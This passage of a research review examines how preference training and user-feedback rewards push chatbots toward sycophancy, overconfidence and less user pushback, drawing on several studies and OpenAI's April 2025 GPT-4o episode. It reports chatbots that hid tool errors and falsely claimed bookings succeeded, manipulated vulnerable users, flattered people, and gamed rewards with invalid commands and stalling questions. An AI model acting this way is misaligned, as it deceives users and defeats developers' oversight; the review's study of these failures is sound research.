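The four reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. Three general-purpose chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with chatbot judges may therefore get more flattery.

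In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. They used questions with known answers and added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some candidate answers. They then measured how much less often the models scored a right answer above an unhedged wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

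In another test, the user suggested a right or wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so they knew that ignorance alone did not explain its agreement with a mistaken user.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge (percentage points) | Agreement with a wrong user | Agreement with a right user |
|---|---|---|---|
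| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 24% | 96% |

Hedging lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. DeBERTa's smaller loss doesn't show that it is a better model, since it performed near chance on several of the tests and had little accuracy to lose. Wrong answers also usually scored higher without a hedge. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the plain version only 2.4% of the time.

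The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. Training with such a reward would discourage hedges even on questions where doubt is appropriate.

However, we can no longer assume that reward models favour long answers. On school maths problems, DeBERTa chose a right answer over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, but 83.7% of the time when the right answer was padded to more than twice its length. The four newer models chose the right answer less often when it was padded, with AllenAI's model falling from 81.2% to 56.2%. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the old bias.

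These tests rely on questions with a single correct answer. A reward model could behave differently on questions without one, which make up much of what people ask chatbots.

### Whether better raters would help

Expert raters, or raters with good tools, might notice when an answer is confident but wrong. Hosking and colleagues found many errors that crowd workers had missed, and they recommend using trained raters with incentives to be careful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a labelling process in which raters could consult search engines and leading chatbots. If a rater still couldn't decide between two answers, the team discarded the pair.

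Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested came from this process. They agreed with wrong users less often than the other two, but lost at least as much accuracy to hedges as AllenAI's model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' tools, because the models differ in other ways and AI models did some of the labelling.

Raters might not reward hedges even if they checked answers more carefully. A rater who has looked up the answer already knows whether it is right, so "I'm not entirely sure" adds nothing. The hedge is useful to someone who can't check the answer, or who needs a reason to check it. Discarding the pairs that raters can't decide between may also remove questions on which an uncertain answer would be best.

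Tests of rater quality could have a similar flaw. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gave 90 raters nine comparisons each, two of which were test questions. Raters who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven. But for test questions, the researchers picked the pairs on which a reward model's predictions were most certain. If that model scores bluffing answers too highly, a rater who rejects a bluff could fail the test.

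### What it costs to remove the biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra comparisons in which an answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

For flattering agreement, the reward models' conflict with the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4% after retraining. The models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and retraining widened the gap. Whether that is a drawback depends on the developer's aim, since a developer who thinks people are too fond of flattery might want a reward model that departs from their choices.

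Fein and colleagues corrected reward models' penalty on hedged answers without retraining the models. They compared a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The average difference gave a direction associated with hedging, and they removed the activations' component along that direction before the model produced its score. This cut the average penalty from 22.6 points to about zero, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

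After the correction, the scores for hedging also depended more on whether the model could identify the right answer. AllenAI's model scored the plain version higher 75.1% of the time on MMLU questions where it could identify the right answer, compared with 40.6% where it couldn't. A chatbot trained on such scores would be rewarded to some extent for hedging when it was likely to be wrong.

The same method failed on agreement with users. On maths questions that AllenAI's model got wrong by itself, it originally agreed 96.3% of the time with users who suggested the right answer. The correction cut this to 27.6%. On maths questions that the model could answer, its agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. On MMLU, the correction reduced agreement with wrong users from 50.0% to 36.2%, but agreement with right users fell much further, from 82.6% to 37.2%. The method could not separate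 correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

A chatbot trained on that reward might contradict users who were right, and those users would have good reason to object. Pushback would then rise even though people were not checking answers more carefully.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that lowers the reward for agreement only when the user is wrong. The penalty is β × log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ is the average exponential factor for answers that agree with the user and m₀ is the average for answers that correct them. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, there is no penalty. They prove that this stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. The proof covers only ideal training, and they have not yet trained a chatbot this way.

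The penalty also requires developers to know which users are wrong. They know this when they plant errors in training prompts, but users' mistakes aren't labelled in ordinary requests. If developers could reliably identify those mistakes, they could reward the chatbot for correcting them and would depend much less on raters' judgement.

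## Comparing answers before and after preference training

Even if reward models give higher scores to confident or flattering answers, a chatbot trained on those scores may not give many more such answers. To find out, researchers have to compare answers from the same model before and after preference training.

### Why compare checkpoints

Two checkpoints saved before and after preference training share everything that came before it. Comparing two products doesn't answer the question, because they also differ in size, training text, hidden instructions and users, any of which could explain why users object less to one chatbot than to another.

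The timing of the first checkpoint also matters. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested four small models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They tested each model in its raw state, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training, for which they tried both RLHF and DPO. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by an average of 25% between the first stage and the last. The models also agreed with fewer than 40% of 1,152 stereotyped statements at the first stage and more than 80% at the last.

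Supervised fine-tuning contributed most to both changes. Someone who compared only the raw and finished models might have blamed preference training.

Even the cleaner comparison, between the checkpoints just before and just after preference training, can understate raters' overall influence. Li and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their models on answers that raters had chosen, so the models began to learn raters' tastes before preference training started.

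### The PRISM-X experiment

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind with real users. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chatbot, on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot answers in 2023. They trained one version with DPO on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other with a variant of DPO that also learned a short numerical profile of each person, so the model could adapt to whoever was asking.

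In 2025, 530 of the original raters, from 52 countries, came back to try four models without knowing which was which. Two were the fine-tuned versions, one was the unmodified Llama model, which served as the baseline, and one was a Llama model given a written description of the participant.

Each participant discussed four subjects: one of their own choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw answers from four models side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

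Participants preferred the fine-tuned models. The personalised model won 31.8% of the opening choices and the pooled-preference model 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for the baseline and 17.7% for the model with the written description. After the full conversations, participants rated the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the baseline and the pooled-preference model 4.3 points higher.

To see how the answers had changed, Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. They then estimated how each trait related to participants' ratings, holding the other traits and length constant.

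| Feature | What it covers | Change with fine-tuning | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters written over the conversation | +297 | +0.64 per 100 characters |
| Specificity | Concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes | +0.46 | +4.88 per point |
| Sycophancy | Excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement | +0.50 | +2.25 per point |
| Relationship-seeking | Acting as a friend instead of a tool | +0.63 | +1.11 per point |
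| Opinionatedness | Taking clear positions instead of hedging | −0.11 | None detected |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough idea of what people were rewarding. The extra specificity and length are associated with about 4.1 rating points, and the extra sycophancy and relationship-seeking with about 1.8. Some of the causation may run in the other direction, since people may talk longer to a model they already like. The opening choices avoid that problem because participants made them after a single answer. In those choices, the pooled-preference model's advantage over the baseline nearly disappeared once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, while the personalised model kept a small advantage.

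The changes in the table are probably larger than the changes from the baseline alone, because Kirk and colleagues compared the two fine-tuned models with the baseline and the model with the written description together. The model with the written description wrote the shortest answers and scored lowest on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. The fine-tuned models' opening answers were 71 characters longer than those of the other two models together, but only about 49 characters longer than the baseline's (355 against 306). The rise in sycophancy over the baseline is therefore probably also less than 0.50. GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when it graded the same conversations again, so its scores are consistent, but people might have scored the conversations differently.

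A bigger limitation is that Meta had already preference-trained the baseline, so PRISM-X measures the effect of a second round of preference training on different data. The first round could have changed answers much more, particularly if it left the model little room to become more agreeable. The second round was also fairly gentle, with a single pass through the data and β set at 0.5.

The participants had also supplied the ratings used to train the models. Most chatbot users have never done this for the model they use, so they may like the resulting answers less than the participants did.

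### Whether users wrote less

Participants in PRISM-X did not send fewer messages to the preference-trained models, as they might have if the training had made them generally more passive. They sent the baseline about 2.9 messages per conversation. They sent the pooled-preference model 0.03 more, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 fewer to 0.09 more, and the personalised model 0.10 more. They wrote roughly 180 characters to the baseline and about 13 more to the personalised model. The difference for the pooled-preference model was 6 characters, which could be chance.

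This is evidence against a general fall in follow-up, but Kirk and colleagues did not record which messages were pushback, and its share could have changed without affecting the total. The 2.9 messages per conversation include the opening request, which leaves 1.9 replies. Suppose a fifth of those replies, or 0.38 per conversation, push back. If users dropped a quarter of that pushback and sent nothing instead, the count would fall by about 0.1, which the confidence interval for the pooled-preference model rules out. If they sent thanks or a new question instead, the count would stay the same.

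The task may also have kept the counts high. Kirk and colleagues told participants to talk to each model long enough to form an opinion, and set a minimum time. Many of the conversations were also about values and feelings, where users have fewer factual errors to catch than in a conversation about a grant deadline.

The measure closest to pushback is a score for how much users agreed with and praised the models. It did not differ detectably between models, but 90% of the human conversations received the lowest possible score, 1. A user who disputed an answer and a user who politely asked something else could both score 1, so the measure could hardly detect a drop in disagreement. Kirk and colleagues released the transcripts, which researchers could still code for pushback.

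They also looked at whether sycophancy spreads from one message to the next. In conversations with the fine-tuned models, each extra point of sycophancy in the model's answer was associated with an extra 0.06 points in the user's next message. At that rate, a 0.50-point increase in the model's sycophancy would correspond to an increase of only 0.03 points in the user's.

Simulated users would be a poor substitute for these participants. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each person, its average score for agreement and praise was 3.41, compared with 1.18 for the real people. A team that used such simulations to compare checkpoints could find little pushback at either one, even if real users would have pushed back often.

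### Clarifying questions

Users may have less to correct if the chatbot asks what they mean before answering. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, examined whether training affects this. They studied three ways people make sure they understand each other: asking what something meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what the other person said. They took 100 emotional-support conversations between people and had models write their own version of each of the supporter's turns, given the conversation up to that point. They measured how well the models matched the supporters on when to do each of these things.

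The main test used Mistral 7B, an open model, with ten checkpoints saved during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during DPO. More supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on how closely the model matched human supporters. With more DPO, the match got worse for all three behaviours. The correlation between the match and the number of DPO training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements, an average of −0.79.

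Those correlations show that the decline was steady, but they don't measure its size. They also don't show that the model asked fewer questions, because a model can match people badly by asking at the wrong moments. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of replies in the fine-tuned model to 16.0% in the DPO model, a borderline difference. Acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but they were too rare for the increase to mean much.

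The choice of starting checkpoint may have exaggerated the damage from DPO. Shaikh and colleagues began DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint that best matched the human supporters, and some of its lead over the other checkpoints was probably luck. A later checkpoint would then look worse even if DPO had no effect. But this luck would not explain a decline that continued across the later checkpoints.

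The decline may come from the preference data. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for DPO, questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones. Models trained on human preferences showed a similar pattern. In a separate set of Llama models, the match with human supporters fell by an average of 39% after RLHF and 42.5% after DPO.

Two later studies are also relevant, though neither repeats the checkpoint comparison. In the 2025 study that also counted repairs, Shaikh and colleagues gave seven chatbots requests taken from WildChat. Some were clear enough to answer directly, while others, such as "I need to remove a heart", needed a clarifying question first. The chatbots responded appropriately to 96% of the clear requests but only about 2% of the others. Chatbots released after the 2023 models therefore still asked too few questions, but these results can't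 show whether preference training was the cause.

*TO-GATE* (2025) describes a way to train a model to ask clarifying questions. The model's questions became more effective with each round of training, so further training doesn't necessarily make a chatbot worse at asking them. Ordinary DPO performed worse in these tests than a method that learned only from good examples, which *TO-GATE* attributes to noise in the automatically generated conversations.

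### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy on part of MMLU was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards. Post-training includes more than preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the increase.

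The formula for a trained chatbot's probabilities shows how preference training could cause such a gap. Suppose that for one kind of question, the starting model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. A is right for 70% of these questions and B for the rest, so the model is calibrated. Raters can't tell which questions are the exceptions, and they choose A 73% of the time, which makes A's reward one point higher than B's. With β at 0.5, as in PRISM-X, the trained chatbot gives A about 95% of the time, although A is still right for only 70% of the questions.

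In this example, training makes the chatbot overconfident but also more accurate. It is right 68% of the time, up from 58%, because it gives the likelier answer more often. Users don't see the probabilities, but they could check an answer by asking the same question in a new conversation. They would get a different answer 42% of the time before training and about 10% of the time afterwards, so after training they would have less reason to suspect a mistake, even when A is wrong.

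There is less evidence about how confident answers sound to users. The reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalised hedges, which suggests that training should remove them. In PRISM-X, though, the fine-tuned models hedged slightly more, as shown by a small fall in their opinionatedness score. That score mixes opinions with facts, so a chatbot could score lower by not taking sides on abortion and still give the wrong grant deadline without any sign of doubt. A better measure would be the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge at each checkpoint, which neither PRISM-X nor the GPT-4 report provides.

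### How chatbots disagree with users

The sycophancy score in PRISM-X counts avoiding disagreement, but a chatbot can also disagree in a way that users fail to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* examined how seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worded their replies to mistaken users. The researchers put false statements into requests for help in five languages. In one version, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement.

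The models signalled a problem with the statement in 65.3% of their answers to such requests. In most cases, fewer than half of those answers said outright that it was wrong. The others used softer wording, such as a Hindi phrase that means "I would like to correct one small thing". Of all answers, 29.4% combined disagreement with praise or confirmation, and the positive part tended to come first. The disagreement was also easy to miss because it took up only two or three lines in answers that averaged 47.

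The researchers then asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. Among English and German speakers, only outright correction reliably shifted ratings in the right direction. Even after outright correction, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect disagreement. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that first affirmed the statement and then disagreed indirectly reliably changed ratings.

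These results come from different products, so they can't establish that preference training made the wording indirect. They do show that a chatbot can disagree with a user without the user noticing. A user who doesn't notice a correction is unlikely to dispute it, even when the user was right.

### How each change could affect pushback

The changes in answers don't all affect pushback in the same direction. The table gives the most likely effect of each change on how often users push back, assuming the others stay the same. These are predictions based on how the features work, and the experiments above did not test them.

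| Change in answers | Likely effect on pushback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Unclear | There are more claims to dispute, but each is easier to overlook. |
| More specific | Higher | Users can compare concrete details with what they know. |
| More sycophantic | Lower | Users hear their own views back and have less to dispute. |
| More relationship-seeking | Lower | Users may feel rude contradicting a chatbot that acts like a friend. |
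| Less opinionated | Lower overall | There are fewer positions to challenge, though hedges may prompt some checks. |
| More confident than accurate | Lower | Users get fewer signs that an answer might be wrong. |
| Fewer well-timed questions | Higher | The chatbot guesses what users mean, so they have more to correct. Much of this will be repair. |
| Less direct disagreement | Lower | Users may not realise that the chatbot has contradicted them. |

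Of the changes that should lower pushback, misplaced confidence and a friendly manner are the most likely to reduce scrutiny, because they could stop users from challenging wrong claims.

Specific answers could also make users either more or less likely to push back. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the grant applicant that applications close "on Monday at 5 p.m., according to section 3 of the notice". The applicant knows where to look and could find the mistake in a minute. But the section number also makes it seem that the chatbot has read the notice, so the applicant may decide not to check.

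## Checking whether users' own reactions feed the training

Raters' choices between answers don't record pushback. Some developers also train on users' reactions to the finished chatbot, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, emoji, and the next message a user types. If a complaint lowers an answer's score, training directly discourages answers that draw pushback, regardless of what raters prefer.

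Developers get users' reactions free and in huge numbers, but they can't tell users to look up facts before reacting, as they can with raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters in general. A conversation reveals a user's views and worries, so training on users' reactions can teach a chatbot to treat different people differently. Findings about one kind of feedback may therefore not hold for the other. PRISM-X, for example, found its rise in sycophancy using ratings that people gave for a study, not reactions from everyday use.

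### How an unnoticed mistake earns full marks

Suppose a developer gives an answer +1 if the user carries on and −1 if the user pushes back. In the grant example, the rewards would be:

| The chatbot's answer | The user's reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right date | Asks for help with the cover letter | +1 |
| Wrong date | Says the notice gives a different date | −1 |
| Wrong date | Asks for help with the cover letter | +1 |
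| Right date | Asks where the notice gives that date | −1 |

If training uses users' reactions as feedback, it rewards a mistake nobody notices as much as a right answer, and penalizes a correct answer when a careful user questions it.

In the earlier example, pushback fell from 19% to 16%, either because the chatbot made fewer mistakes or because users caught fewer of them. Either change raises the average reward from 0.62 (1 − 2 × 0.19) to 0.68 (1 − 2 × 0.16), so training rewards both equally.

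Training also rewards accuracy less as users object less. In that example, users at first pushed back on 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so the average reward was 0.2 for a wrong answer and 0.8 for a right one, a difference of 0.6. If users pushed back on only 15% of wrong answers, the average reward for a wrong answer would rise to 0.7 and the difference would shrink to 0.1. A developer who kept retraining on new reactions, with no other reward for accuracy, could end up giving the chatbot little incentive to be right.

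### Avoiding complaints from simulated users

Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot, on approval and disapproval from users played by another language model. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned the error. As training went on, the chatbot stopped mentioning errors and often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it tried to talk the user out of the trip.

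The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the chatbot began steering users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice, but its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change. Similarly, if pushback fell only among the users least likely to check answers, an average across all users could hide the fall.

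The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers in these settings, so the experiments don't show how often real people would reward them. The simulated users also gave feedback within a turn or two, while a real traveller would eventually discover the missing ticket and might complain then.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a milder version of the problem reached real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

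OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

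OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well. None of the tests measured sycophancy. User feedback had also helped to train the model, and a test based on users' approval is unlikely to catch a fault that comes from training on that approval.

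By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had been monitoring user feedback among other signals, so that feedback may have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as unreliability or deception even when A/B tests looked good, and planned an optional trial phase for some new versions. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not promise to stop training on users' reactions. The added weight could help when an applicant misses the deadline and blames the chatbot, but not when the applicant never finds out what went wrong.

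Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI also published no figures on how often users challenged the model, so we don't know whether they checked its answers less.

### Experiments in live products

A Meta experiment isolated the effect of rewarding users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

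| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on raters' choices, so raters would probably have liked the new answers less even though users gave them more hearts. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

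Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and the two versions trained on hearts tended to bring conversations to a close. They ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Users may be less likely to question a fact after a warm farewell, but Han and colleagues did not count pushback. The rate of hearts also rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users have fewer facts to dispute.

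Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, penalises dissatisfaction more directly. In March 2026 it described retraining its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. The second figure makes it more likely that the code had improved, since users tend to remove code that fails, although they also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

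Composer also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems. They argue that real users are hard to fool, so each trick reveals a flaw in the training system. That is plausible when a trick leaves users without working code, but users' reactions won't reveal errors they don't notice.

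### Mining users' next messages

Since few users click to rate answers, researchers have tried to extract feedback from what users write next. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted this feedback into five categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. They read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a site where people try out chatbots, and removed unsuitable ones. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback, of which 37 were rephrasings, 31 pointed out errors and only nine were praise.

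The researchers left out a sixth category from earlier research, in which the user ignores an error and continues, because they had no record of which answers were wrong. This category is the unnoticed mistake in the reward table. It may be common, since other researchers marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback in a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot.

A language model then searched the full collection and extracted 173,859 examples. In a test against the hand-labelled conversations, only 43% of what it extracted matched the human labels. Models trained on the praised answers still beat the original models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the original models were raw text predictors, which would probably have improved after training on almost any set of reasonable chatbot answers.

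Liu and colleagues looked more closely at whether this feedback is good enough for training. They used the same five categories to label every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in nearly every turn from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure is inflated because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in those conversations.

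Other teams have counted far less feedback in WildChat. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, classified 17% of users' follow-up messages as negative and 1% as positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, reported that in about 36% of follow-ups, users tried a request again and included some feedback. When these labels are used as rewards, the wording of the labelling instructions affects which answers training discourages.

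Praise was a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. Complaints seemed more informative. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints were about poor answers.

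Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on this feedback in several ways. One method, KTO, makes praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. The other methods trained the small models on new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, which was sometimes given the user's complaint first. The table shows the results for one of the two models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
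|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Rewarding praise and penalising complaints barely helped. Using the content of the complaints improved performance on short questions but hurt it on harder ones, and the other model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern on WildChat data. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

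Peng and colleagues had better results with a reward model. They scored answers from 1 to 4 according to the user's next message, with 1 for outright rejection, 2 for correcting an error, 3 for engaging with the answer and 4 for clear satisfaction. On a test where the weaker answer has the more attractive style, the larger of their two models chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. The complaints that users do make therefore contain useful information about accuracy.

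The training data also excluded most neutral messages. If a user misses an error and moves on to something new, the answer usually gets no score instead of a high one. This removes much of the reward for unnoticed mistakes, although the model could still learn to prefer the kinds of error users seldom catch.

Even a small share of unjustified complaints can do a lot of damage. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 complaints about appropriate refusals, about 0.3% of their data. Without this correction, their smaller model's accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. They did not make a similar correction for complaints about accurate answers, so a user who disputed a correct deadline would still lower that answer's score.

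### Using pushback as a correction

Developers can also use a complaint to work out what the answer should have been. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its answer using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. To test this on reasoning, they simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in a maths solution without correcting it. Average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning tests, two of which covered more than maths.

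Those simulated users were always right because they relied on errors that people had already marked, but real feedback was less dependable. In tests of how well the model followed instructions and suited individual users, training on WildChat feedback gained only about 3 percentage points. When the researchers used reward models to filter out poor examples, the gains rose to about 18 to 23 points. The method still depended on a conventional reward model, so it could pick up that model's biases.

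Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a separate reward model. They showed a model the user's next message and recalculated how likely it would have been to write each piece of its original answer:

signal = log(probability after seeing the reply) − log(probability before seeing it)

If the user replies that the notice gives Friday, "Monday" becomes less likely and training discourages it, while the rest of the answer may hardly change. A request for help with the cover letter is unrelated to the date, so it should leave the probability of "Monday" roughly unchanged. If the user doesn't reply, there is no signal. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 62.5% to 63.3% on a broad knowledge test and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test.

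Learning from corrections has its own risk, since the user may be wrong. If the notice really does give Monday, a chatbot that learns from the user's "Friday" becomes less accurate and more sycophantic. Corrections are also less common than simple approval scores, though they provide more detail, so *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a system that trains personal assistants as people use them, combines both.

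### Rewarding the result of the whole conversation

Multi-turn rewards judge an answer by where the conversation ends up. In Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible answer, and the answer's reward is the average score of those continuations:

score = task success − length penalty + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a known solution. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Some made-up numbers show how this changes the rewards in the grant example:

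| What happens | Task success | Length penalty | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date is right the first time | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| The date is wrong, and the user gets it corrected | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| The date is wrong, and nobody notices | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An unnoticed mistake now gets the worst score, while pushback that leads to a correction lowers the score only slightly, for the extra length. Wu and colleagues' best version raised a small model's accuracy on difficult maths conversations from 11.0% to 16.5%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. The researchers did not measure pushback.

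This protection requires a known solution, which ordinary requests rarely have. If a developer used the user's final satisfaction instead, a mistake the user didn't notice would again receive a high score, no matter how many turns the reward covered.

Rewards can also encourage users to take part. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that asks users about their preferences and loses reward whenever they answer that they don't care. A user who stops paying attention lowers the reward in this system, but would raise it under the simple scheme in the first table.

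### What to ask a developer

Product announcements seldom explain how users' reactions affect training. These questions would help to establish whether a developer rewards accuracy or merely the absence of complaints:

1. Do users' reactions affect training, decisions about which version to release, or both? Even if the training itself ignores them, choosing the version with the fewest complaints can favour one whose mistakes are harder to notice.
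2. What score does an answer get when the user checks or challenges it? A developer who treats every check as dissatisfaction penalises careful users' questions about right answers.
3. What score does it get when the user says thanks, changes the subject or leaves? Unnoticed mistakes and silent departures both fall into this group, so it matters whether these answers count as successes or drop out of the data.
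4. Does anyone establish whether a complaint was justified before it counts?
5. Does training use what the complaint said, or only the fact that the user complained?
6. Is there a separate reward for accuracy, where does it come from, and how much weight does it have? OpenAI's account suggests that a new signal can cause trouble by weakening an older one.
7. How long after an answer does the developer keep collecting reactions? A missed deadline may not come to light for weeks.
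8. Does the developer measure how many known errors users catch, and compare that figure between versions?

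## Testing whether people catch fewer errors after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether people catch fewer known errors in a model's answers after RLHF. They showed people answers from the same model before and after training, asked whether each answer was right, and compared these judgments with the truth. People approved many more wrong answers from the trained model. This is the most direct evidence that RLHF makes errors harder to catch, but other researchers later found serious problems in the training code.

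### The two tasks

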